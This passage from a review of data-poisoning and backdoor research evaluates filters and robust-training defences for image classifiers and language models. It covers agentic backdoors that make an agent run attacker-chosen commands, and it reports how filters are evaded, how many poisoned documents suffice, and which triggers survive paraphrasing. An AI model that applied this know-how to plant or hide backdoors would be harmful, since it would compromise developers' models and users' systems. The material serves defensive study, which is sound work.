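A loss filter removes the samples with the highest training loss, because harmful samples should conflict with what the model learns from the rest. However, the model used to calculate the losses has already been trained on the poison. Two of the three attacks by Koh and colleagues exploit this. The attacker first picks a bad model, one that makes many errors on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well, and then chooses poisoned samples that this model also fits well. If training produces something close to the bad model, the poisoned samples have low loss and the filter keeps them.

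On the Enron data, an older attack that added whichever samples currently had the highest loss raised the error to only 10.0% under the loss filter, even after Koh and colleagues had improved it in other respects. The version that aimed at a chosen bad model raised it to 23.7%.

Other older attacks failed too. The usual method at the time adjusted each poisoned sample separately, in whatever direction increased the test error. Even with the samples confined to the filter's boundary, this method never raised the Enron error above 10%. Adding real examples with false labels was much less effective than the new attacks. A defender who had tested only against these older attacks would have overrated the five filters.

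Koh and colleagues also tested whether regularization would help. Regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective, which limits how far any one sample can pull the model. Under the class-centre filter, stronger regularization generally led to a higher test error. Their explanation is that a tightly constrained model cannot fit both a small poisoned group and the clean data, so it gets more of the clean data wrong, while a more flexible model can fit both. Under the loss filter, stronger regularization sometimes helped, because the model no longer fitted some of the poison and the filter removed it.

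### How much the attacker had to know

These attackers knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, which a real attacker may not. Koh and colleagues also tested the attacks when the defender used a different loss function than the attacker expected, or stopped training after a single pass through the data. The attacks still worked under four of the filters, but the loss filter now reduced the damage substantially. A defender may therefore benefit from keeping the details of training secret, at least while the attacker guesses them wrong.

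The attacks also only had to get past automatic filters. A poisoned email was a list of word counts, which might not correspond to any grammatical message, and a human reader might well have disagreed with its label. Because the attacks were indiscriminate, an ordinary accuracy test would probably reveal the damage. To raise the error to 24%, the attacker had to change the model's behaviour on a large part of all email, whereas an attacker with one target can leave its behaviour on the rest unchanged.

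### What clean-label poison leaves to find

In a targeted clean-label attack without a trigger, the attacker slightly alters a small number of training images to make the model misclassify one particular image. This target image does not have to appear in the training data.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, explain these attacks in terms of gradients. A sample's gradient gives the direction in which training on that sample moves the model's parameters. For the attack to work, the poisoned images together have to move the parameters in roughly the same direction as the target image would if it carried the attacker's label:

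gradient of (target image, attacker's label) ≈ average gradient of the poisoned images

This has to hold throughout training. It doesn't restrict how the poisoned images look, and they may lie anywhere among the clean ones by the measures a filter uses.

Usually only a few of the poisoned images matter, because small changes to a photograph can rarely produce the right gradient in a network with very many parameters. Yang and colleagues took 500 images that an attack called Gradient Matching had poisoned for CIFAR-10, and searched for the smallest group that still made the attack succeed. When they trained a network from scratch, that group was about 40 images, or 8%. When they retrained only the last layer of an existing network, where the gradient is easier to match, about 90% of the images poisoned by a different attack were effective.

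A filter could therefore remove 460 of the 500 poisoned images, a recall of 92%, without stopping the attack. Yang and colleagues found that the effective images were neither those with the highest loss nor those the model was least confident about. Dropping samples by either measure removed more clean images and still left effective poisoned images in the data.

But after a few passes through the data, before the attack had taken effect, the gradients of the effective poisoned images no longer resembled those of other images in their class or one another. Yang and colleagues' training method repeatedly drops samples whose gradients are isolated in this way. Their result suggests that poison can have a normal appearance, label and loss but still affect training in an unusual way.

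Some filters can catch poisoned samples even when their labels are correct. Koh and colleagues point out that a sample can fool a human expert and still be a statistical outlier. In a 2022 comparison, SPECTRE removed all the poisoned samples from a clean-label backdoor attack, but other attacks in that comparison defeated it.

### Attacks that remove the separation

That comparison comes from *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all depend on poisoned and clean samples forming separate groups in the network's representations. Qi and colleagues asked whether a backdoor has to produce this separation. Other researchers had already removed it, but only by letting the attacker control training, whereas Qi and colleagues studied an attacker who could only contribute data.

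The usual explanations for the separation are that the network responds unusually strongly to the trigger, or that it learns the trigger as a shortcut, unrelated to the features it uses for ordinary images. Under either explanation, the separation should shrink if the trigger alone does not reliably predict the label. Qi and colleagues therefore designed two attacks in which the network had to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image.

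One study put 150 poisoned images with the attacker's label into CIFAR-10 and tested four filters. SCAn, which the older comparisons did not include, also looks for two groups within a class.

| Filter | Poison removed, six older attacks | Poison removed, new attack with a blended trigger | Poison removed, new attack with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
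| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

SPECTRE was clearly the best filter against the older attacks. It removed only 0.2% of the clean images, and no older attack succeeded more than 8% of the time afterwards. It was almost useless against the new attacks. After filtering and retraining, the blended-trigger attack still succeeded 62–78% of the time, depending on the filter, and the attack with patches 93–98%.

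The share of poison a filter removes can be a poor predictor of whether the attack will still work. Spectral signatures removed about 63% of the poison in two of the older attacks, but one then succeeded 1% of the time and the other 96%.

Concealment made the blended attack less successful. Without any filter, the new version succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89% for the ordinary one, and stronger concealment reduced this further. With about 1,000 poisoned images, the filters began to detect the new attacks again, because so many examples of the trigger left a clear statistical mark. Qi and colleagues also found that poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best dividing line between them. A defender lacks that knowledge, but a better filter might find the remaining difference without it.

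SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison when the ordinary blended attack was reduced to 50 images, so using less poison was not enough by itself. The attacker had to design the poison with the filters in mind. These tests used fairly small image classifiers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the tests do show that poisoned data does not always separate from clean data.

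### Is a trigger different from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more fundamental objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. The classical theory of outliers assumes that most of the data come from a distribution with a known structure, such as a bell curve, but nobody has such a description for photographs. Without one, they argue, a trigger is just another feature of the data, and a detector has no basis for treating it differently from natural features.

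Their first example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to label pictures of other things "cat" if they contained a hat. The hats work as a backdoor trigger, but a photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible, and "cat" is the right label.

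In another example, nobody changes the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier label the picture "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made a classifier more likely to label them as deer. An attacker could use these features as triggers, and a filter would have no poison to remove.

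The argument becomes sharper if one imagines two identical datasets. In one, an attacker added the cats in hats. In the other, a few owners happened to like dressing up their cats. A detector that receives only the data must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Every working defence therefore has to assume something about the clean data or about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

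| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in a network's representations | An adaptive attack can mix them, as Qi and colleagues showed |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a very small change to the image | The attacker can use something else, such as a hat |
| Learning from the poison does not improve accuracy on clean samples | Clean-label poison can be consistent with the clean samples |
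| Features that appear in more samples than the attacker controls are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare |

Defences that rely on the last assumption can come with proofs, but Khaddaj and colleagues note that the proofs cover only small amounts of poisoned data if the model is to stay reasonably accurate.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by the effect of adding one more sample. Let g(k) be the model's average output on samples with a certain feature, when exactly k other samples with that feature are in the training data. The output here is the model's score for the label on the sample minus its highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is

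s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A picture of a rare dog breed has high strength because one more example noticeably improves the model's performance on that breed, while one more picture containing grass changes very little. A working trigger should also be strong, because the model's output on triggered samples is low when the training data contains no poison and high when it contains all of it, so the output must rise at some point as poison is added. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for singling out the attacker's.

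The defender does not know which feature to measure, so the method estimates the effect of every training sample on every other:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.
2. For each sample, fit a formula that predicts the models' output on it by adding up one weight for every training sample present.
3. Search for groups of samples that strongly raise the output on one another. Poisoned samples should form such a group, since each one teaches the model the same trigger.
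4. Score each sample by how often it appears in these groups, remove the highest-scoring 10%, and retrain.

Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the best group consists of exactly the poisoned samples if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature of the same size and the formulas in step 2 are accurate enough. The proof also requires the defender to know how many samples are poisoned and to find the best group. Neither is realistic, so the method tries ten group sizes and uses an approximate search, which the proof does not cover.

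They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 in eight set-ups, four with false labels and four with correct ones, with 1.5–10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 16% to 99%. Filtering reduced it to between 0.8% and 3.6%. Spectral signatures, another defence, left the rate above 70% in three set-ups. The strongest competitor was a defence that assumes training on poisoned data does not improve performance on clean samples. It kept the rate below 1% in six set-ups, but left it at 10% and 26% in two with correctly labelled poison, where one would expect that assumption to be weakest.

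Khaddaj and colleagues report results for SPECTRE in six set-ups, and in most of them it hardly reduced the attack success rate. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, it had removed nearly all the poison of ordinary attacks. The two teams used different networks and amounts of poison, but neither explains why their results differ, so a filter's good results in one laboratory may depend on details nobody has identified.

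The strongest-feature method has serious drawbacks. It reduced accuracy on clean images by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. It also required training 100,000 models for a single experiment. This took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors, and was possible only because each model was small and trained in about 40 seconds. No developer could do this with a model that takes weeks to train.

The method's main assumption also failed in one set-up, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues had trained each model on half of the data, which already contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. They solved this by training each model on 30% of the data and removing 20% of the samples. They noticed the failure by comparing their estimates with a list of the poisoned images, but a real defender would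 not have such a list. They also did not test an attack designed against the method. An attacker who knew about it might, for instance, add enough poison to cause this failure deliberately.

### What the argument rules out

The two identical datasets show that no detector can be right about every dataset from the data alone. Developers rarely need such a detector, because they often know more than the data contain, such as who supplied each sample and when. If all the cats in hats came from one new account in the same week, an attack is much more likely than if they came from hundreds of accounts over several years. Koh and colleagues describe an early defence that used arrival times, on the theory that an attack shows up only in short periods. A trusted set of clean data can also settle some cases, if hats are much rarer in it than in the suspect data.

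In other cases, the developer may not need to know whether there was an attack. If a classifier labels anything with a hat as a cat, adding pictures of dogs in hats might correct the fault without discarding any data. A search for strong features can help find such faults. But a rare dog breed is also a strong feature, and removing its pictures would make the model worse, so someone has to review what the search finds and decide what to do about it.

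A filter that an attacker can evade may still limit the attack, because the attacker needs enough poison for the attack to work but not so much, or so obvious, that the filter removes it. The filter succeeds if no amount or design of poison meets both conditions. None of the attacks that Koh and colleagues tried on the handwritten digits met both with up to 3% poison, but 150 poisoned images were enough to meet both in the CIFAR-10 backdoor attacks of Qi and colleagues.

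## Do the filters work on the training data of language models?

A filter protects a language model if it lets through fewer poisoned documents than the attack needs. Both numbers can differ greatly from those in the image experiments. An attacker can try to poison the data used for pretraining or for fine-tuning. Pretraining, the first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text, can use hundreds of millions of documents, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning often uses only thousands or tens of thousands of examples, written by people or by other models.

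### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. That is a very large amount of text for a large model, so the attack seemed less practical as models grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

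The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the standard amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and ran each combination three times.

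Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and a stretch of random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, it learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues note that a larger model also learns more from each example, which may offset the dilution by clean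 text.

A second backdoor, tested on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, makes the model switch from English to German. Training resumed from the halfway point, with the poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The samples were less effective when many were packed into the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

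With further training on clean text, this second backdoor's success rate fell gradually over at least 1,700 steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to say why. They also report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through post-training, the later phases that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

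These results cover models of up to 13 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger. Writing gibberish and changing language are simple behaviours, and a backdoor more useful to an attacker may need more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues did not test any data filter.

### What would a filter have to catch?

For a rough calculation from their numbers, suppose that the 260 billion tokens come in 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that 250 documents are poisoned. A filter with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% removes about 248 poisoned documents and about 2.6 million clean ones, so only about one in 10,500 discarded documents is poisoned.

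The filter would still protect the model, because it leaves only two or three poisoned documents, and even 100 failed in the experiment. The loss of 1% of the clean text is also small by the standards of web data, where LAION's curators discarded more than half of their image-caption pairs for quality reasons.

An attacker who expects the filter can supply more poison. To leave 250 documents in the data, the attacker needs 250 / (1 − recall):

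| Recall of the filter | Poisoned documents left out of 250 | Documents needed to leave 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 625 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |

Even the weakest of these filters would stop an attacker who supplied only 250 documents. But placing 625 documents on the web may not be much harder than placing 250, whereas placing 25,000 would take much more work and be more likely to attract attention.

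The calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same chance of being caught, but filters tend to miss whole types of poison. SPECTRE, for example, caught nearly all the poison from older image attacks but almost none from the two that Qi and colleagues designed. If an attacker finds a way of writing that the filter consistently accepts, 250 documents are enough again. The hard part is therefore reaching 99% recall on attacks nobody has seen before, for which a developer cannot measure recall.

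### A backdoor that survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data and used clean data in all three stages of post-training.

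One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a type of file path that can occur naturally on a particular company's computers. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times. The success rate for a single attempt cannot be higher.

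With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest. The rare string worked on 10.5% and 2.1%, respectively. General ability was practically unchanged, with a score of 58.5% on a set of standard tests compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as evidence that pretraining backdoors survive post-training, but the appendix to the Souly paper reports the opposite. The newer experiment, in which the backdoors did last, is better evidence. It tested a different behaviour and used a different kind of poison, which may explain the different result.

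The form of the poison also matters for filtering. Poisoned documents that imitated conversations with an agent had little effect after post-training. Documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose worked much better, and they have no fixed format for a filter to recognise. Hu and colleagues did not test a filter, but they argue that one would need near-perfect recall because the attacker needs so little poison.

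Hu and colleagues' own figures only partly support this. A poison share of 0.1% is about 500,000 of their short documents. In single runs with the rare-string trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 20.0% of the time at that share, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. Removing 90% of the poison at random would therefore have cut the success rate from 20% to about 1%. That might still be too high for an attack that can take over a user's computer, and an attacker could compensate by adding more poison. Hu and colleagues did not test the lower shares with the path trigger, which was far more effective at 0.1%.

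Two suggested alternatives to filtering are to prefer text from known sources and to check an agent's commands before they run. Follow-up work from 2026 found that such poison can enter realistic pipelines for collecting web text, so a developer cannot count on the usual cleaning to stop it.

### When poison is less surprising than clean text

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for researchers to poison, filter and train on repeatedly, so there is more direct evidence about filters. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who offers developers data that improves their scores on a standard test but also contains a backdoor. With 2–10% of the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded on 82–100% of triggered inputs, and scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario.

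The team applied a perplexity filter to three of these poisoned datasets and allowed it a false-positive rate of at most 5%. It caught 2.8% of the poison in a set of multiple-choice questions and none in the other two. The poisoned texts were more predictable than the clean ones:

| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
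| Sentiment of tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Harmless but sensitive questions | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

In the last two datasets, the trigger was a topic, so the poisoned texts contained no strange words. Clean tweets probably have high perplexity because many are informal or fragmentary. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) reports the same reversal in another fine-tuning set, where the poisoned samples were easier to predict because they repeated an instruction.

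Wu and colleagues also tried a filter that removes the examples with the highest training loss. They measured the probability that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for a filter no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The results were 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. The model had already trained on the poisoned examples for two passes and fitted them better than almost all the clean data, much as Koh and colleagues' linear classifiers fitted the poisoned data in their work.

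A value so close to zero means that the filter ranked the examples almost exactly backwards, so a filter that removed the examples with the lowest loss would have caught the poison. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help. But a defender would have to know in advance whether the poison would have high or low loss, and the clean examples that the model has learned best also have low loss. An attacker who expected such a filter could try to make poison with average loss.

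### Rewriting the data

A developer can have another language model rewrite all the examples, instead of removing suspicious ones, in the hope that this removes the trigger. Wu and colleagues tested this on the multiple-choice questions with three commercial models. Rare words used as triggers disappeared completely, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8% of the examples.

Two other triggers, a change in how the answer options were labelled and the topic of the question, survived rewriting in more than 99% of cases. Models trained on the rewritten questions still produced the attacker's answer on at least 99.4% of triggered inputs. The rewriting models kept the format and meaning because a faithful paraphrase is supposed to keep them. Rewriting therefore seems useful against triggers that add nothing to a text, but not against those that are part of what the text is about. Wu and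 colleagues ran each configuration only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Anomaly detection on crowdsourced examples

Many developers fine-tune models on conversations contributed by the public. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested whether one contributor could make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. In their main experiments, they added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones. For one model with 14 billion parameters, they could then recover 8.4% of other people's mathematics questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

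They then tested three anomaly detectors designed for text, each set to flag 2% of the examples, and a language model acting as judge. The best result came from CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text looks like, when it examined only the answers. Its recall was 0.388, and its precision, the share of flagged examples that were really poisoned, was 0.369. Researchers often combine these two measures into one number, F1:

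F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.378

In this case, the detector found about 38 poisoned examples but also flagged about 65 clean ones. Most other combinations of detector and text found no poison at all. The judge had a recall of 0.041. It checked whether each example was relevant, responsive and safe, and the poisoned examples were ordinary mathematics questions and answers.

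Even the best detector would probably not have stopped the attack. Removing 38 poisoned examples would leave about 60, and in a separate test 50 were enough to raise the recovery rate for the same 14-billion-parameter model to 3.7 times the rate without poison. Furukawa and Oprea did not, however, retrain a model on the filtered data.

Counting repeated requests might have been an easier way to find the poison. The team removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, separately for questions and answers. One detector's precision and recall on the questions imply that only about five distinct poisoned questions remained after this step. If so, the attacker had sent a few requests many times. The attacker could respond to a count by varying the wording, so this method would need its own test.

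Comparing examples across a whole dataset has worked well on other kinds of data. TraceGuard, a filter for captioned images by Li and colleagues, caught at least 90% of the poison in each of its main tests. However, it relies partly on comparing images with their captions, so its results do not apply directly to text alone.

### Phantom Transfer: filters that know the attack

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and later revised) reports the most thorough test of filters on fine-tuning data. The poison consisted of short, ordinary-looking answers written by another language model. Training on these answers gave a model a liking for Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, though the answers did not openly mention the target. The team fine-tuned four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

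The team first checked that their filters could catch other attacks. One filter compared how often each word occurred in the suspect data and in a reference set, and the other used a language model as a judge. Both found every poisoned sample in a standard backdoor attack with a fixed trigger word. The word filter removed no clean samples, while the judge removed 6% of them. When the team gave the judge a description of how the attack worked, it also caught every poisoned sample in four other datasets with subtler poisoning. The word filter caught none of the poisoned samples in one of those four.

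Neither filter flagged more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer poison. On clean data they had flagged 3.6% and 7.8%, so they flagged poison hardly more often than they wrongly flagged clean data. The results changed little when the judge received a full description of the attack, including the target and some examples, or when the word filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference.

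The team also trained models on the filtered data and asked each of them 50 questions about its favourite things in various categories. The attack success rate is the share of answers that named the target. It was close to zero for models trained on clean data. For GPT-4.1 mini, the results were:

| Target | Random 10% removed | Informed judge | All answers paraphrased | SPECTRE | Classifier trained on the poison |
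|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 56% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 82% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 57% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% | 36% |

Three other representation-based filters, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, left the attacks with success rates of 30–78%. The classifier in the last column had the greatest advantage because it was trained on real poison samples for all four targets. Even so, it was only about 30% accurate at sorting samples into five groups (clean and the four targets), compared with 20% for guessing, and it stopped one attack out of four.

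Paraphrasing clearly weakened some of the attacks, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call it marginal. For GPT-4.1 mini, it more than halved the success rate for three of the four targets. For GPT-4.1, it reduced the rate from 33% to 8% for Stalin, but only from 80% to 60% for Reagan. With 50 questions per test, differences of about ten percentage points may be due to chance. A developer still could not rely on paraphrasing as a defence.

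When the team questioned the finished models directly, a judge noticed something wrong in every test of the simple attack, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### What a wholly poisoned dataset can show

Most of the datasets in these tests were 100% poisoned. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE need a clean majority, so their failure here is weak evidence of how they would perform if only a small part of the data were poisoned in this way.

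The same objection does not apply to the word filter or the judge, since both used outside information. Their low recall is stronger evidence that the poison is hard to recognise. A sample may contain nothing wrong in itself and still be harmful because of its origin, as with the two identical datasets that Khaddaj and colleagues imagined.

Retraining on the filtered data was also an unusually hard test. If every sample is poisoned, a filter that removes 90% of them leaves a smaller dataset that is still entirely poisoned. In an ordinary attack, the same filter would leave mostly clean data. The versions with a trigger were closer to an ordinary attack because half of their samples were clean, and they too survived paraphrasing and the informed judge. But half is far more than most attackers could control, and would be realistic mainly when a developer gets a large part of a fine-tuning set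 from a single dishonest supplier.

### Does the count or the share of poison matter?

Draganov and colleagues also varied the amount of poison, and their result contradicts the one from pretraining. They fine-tuned a model on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples, then on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. The attack was about equally strong in both cases, so its strength depended on the share of poisoned samples, which stayed at 40%, rather than their number.

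Fine-tuning alone does not explain the difference. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. When they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result. Furukawa and Oprea also found that a fixed number of poisoned examples worked about equally well in fine-tuning sets of different sizes.

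| Experiment | Behaviour the attacker wanted | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish or German after a trigger | Count |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | Count |
| Furukawa and Oprea, fine-tuning | Revealing other people's questions on request | Count |
| Draganov and colleagues, fine-tuning | A general liking for a target, with no trigger | Share |

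Hu and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data always changed together, and the effects of the two cannot be separated.

A possible explanation is that a rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger. A general preference, however, affects ordinary answers, so every clean answer may weaken it. The results in the table fit this explanation, but none of the experiments tested it directly. The evidence that the share of poisoned data matters is also more limited, since Draganov and colleagues compared datasets that differed in size only by a factor of two, while the fine-tuning sets of Souly and colleagues differed by a factor of up to 100.

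Diluting the poisoned data, as the NSA and its partners recommend, can help against attacks that depend on the poisoned share of the training data, even when no filter recognises the poison. If an attack depends instead on the number of poisoned documents, the filter has to reduce that number below the level at which the attack works, however large the collection is.

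## Can a model be trained so that poisoned data does little harm?

Robust training accepts that some poison will reach the model and tries to limit what it does there. Most models learn in small steps, each based on a batch of samples:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × average gradient of the batch

A poisoned sample changes the model only through its share of the average gradient. The defender can leave out some gradients, shrink them, or alter the samples before calculating their gradients, and doesn't have to be certain which samples are malicious.

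The main experiments on these methods date from 2018 to 2022 and used regression models and small classifiers. They are therefore more useful for understanding how each method works than for predicting how well it would perform on the large language models of 2026.

### Refitting without the worst-fitting samples

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced TRIM, a defence for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The paper also introduced new attacks, including one on a model that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Poisoning 20% of the training data changed the recommended dose by at least 139% for half of the patients.

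The defender tells TRIM how many clean samples there are, say n. It then works as follows:

1. Pick n samples at random and fit a model to them.
2. Calculate this model's error on every sample, including those left out.
3. Keep the n samples with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the kept samples stops falling.

Unlike an ordinary loss filter, TRIM rescores the samples after every refit, so a clean sample dropped in one round can return in the next. Poisoned samples can stay among the n that TRIM keeps only if they fit the model about as well as clean data does, so they should distort the model little.

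Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on models that predict warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, at poisoning rates of 4–20%. Without a defence, poisoning multiplied the mean squared error by up to 155.7. With TRIM, the error was at most 1% higher than the unpoisoned model's, and sometimes lower.

They also proved a bound, and for ordinary regression the argument is short. Suppose there are n clean samples and αn poisoned ones, and E is the average squared error of a model fitted to the clean samples alone. If TRIM finds the best possible set of n samples, their total error is at most nE, because it could have chosen the clean ones. At least (1 − α)n of the samples it keeps are clean, so the average squared error on those is at most

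nE / ((1 − α)n) = E / (1 − α)

For α = 20%, the bound is 1.25E. However, TRIM improves its choice of samples step by step and may not find the best one. The bound also leaves out the clean samples that TRIM dropped, up to a fifth of them in this case. A targeted attack could confine its errors to that fifth, and Jagielski and colleagues tested only indiscriminate attacks.

### When the defender guesses wrong

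In practice, a defender does not know n. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned the same three kinds of data at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0 to 10%. The error rose when the assumed rate was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM discarded useful clean samples. Their own version, iTrim, searches for the right rate, and they report that it was effective against the attacks they tried on 26 datasets.

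One of those attacks keeps a sample's features realistic but moves the value to be predicted to the opposite end of its range. On the warfarin data, adding 2% poisoned data raised the median error of seven kinds of model from 8.49 to 11.07. The dataset's 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of it on average, so a single dishonest contributor could have added nearly that much poisoned data.

Of the seven models, Huber regression was barely affected, going from 8.40 to 8.46. This older method gives less weight to samples with large errors. Yet when Jagielski and colleagues used it against their own attack on the house price data, its error was 3.28 times that of a model with no defence. Their attack kept the poisoned samples close to the clean data, so they did not produce the large errors that would have reduced their weight.

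In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built a stronger attack that calculates each poisoned sample based on those already added. They also object that TRIM could take exponential time in the worst case. This objection is weak in practice because it rests on an upper limit. Jagielski and colleagues never needed more than a few dozen rounds, and TRIM took 0.02 seconds on the house price data.

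Flexible models are a more serious problem. Müller and colleagues point out that a neural network can fit both poisoned and clean samples if they don't contradict each other. The model's errors on the poisoned samples are then small, which gives a method like TRIM no basis for dropping them.

### SEVER: looking for a common direction

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look at gradients instead of errors. When training ends, the gradients of all the samples roughly cancel out, since otherwise the model would still be moving. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, then

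ε × average poisoned gradient ≈ −(1 − ε) × average clean gradient

When 1% of the training data is poisoned, the average poisoned gradient must be 99 times as long as the average clean one and point in the opposite direction. So if an attack has pushed the model far from what the clean data support, the poisoned gradients should be large and point in the same direction as each other.

SEVER finds that direction with the same calculation as spectral signatures, applied to gradients instead of representations:

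1. Train the model normally.
2. Calculate each sample's gradient at the final parameters and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared distance along that direction, drop the highest-scoring samples, and train again.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their defence, SEVER, on the Enron emails, using the attack method that Koh and colleagues had used to defeat the five classical filters. With 1% of the data poisoned, SEVER's worst test error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43–20.48% for the other defences. Test error on clean data was 3%. With 3% of the data poisoned, SEVER's worst test error rose to 13.53%.

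The cause was poison that the first model happened to classify correctly. These samples had a gradient of zero, so SEVER could not detect them until it had removed other poison and retrained. Six of 48 attacks exploited this. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six, but the researchers added it after seeing which attacks had succeeded. They also used the true share of poison to decide how many samples to remove, and a real defender would have to guess that share.

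SEVER comes with a proof that its accuracy does not fall as the number of features grows. The proof assumes that clean gradients do not vary too much in any direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues concede that real data often vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, and that this variation could hide the poison.

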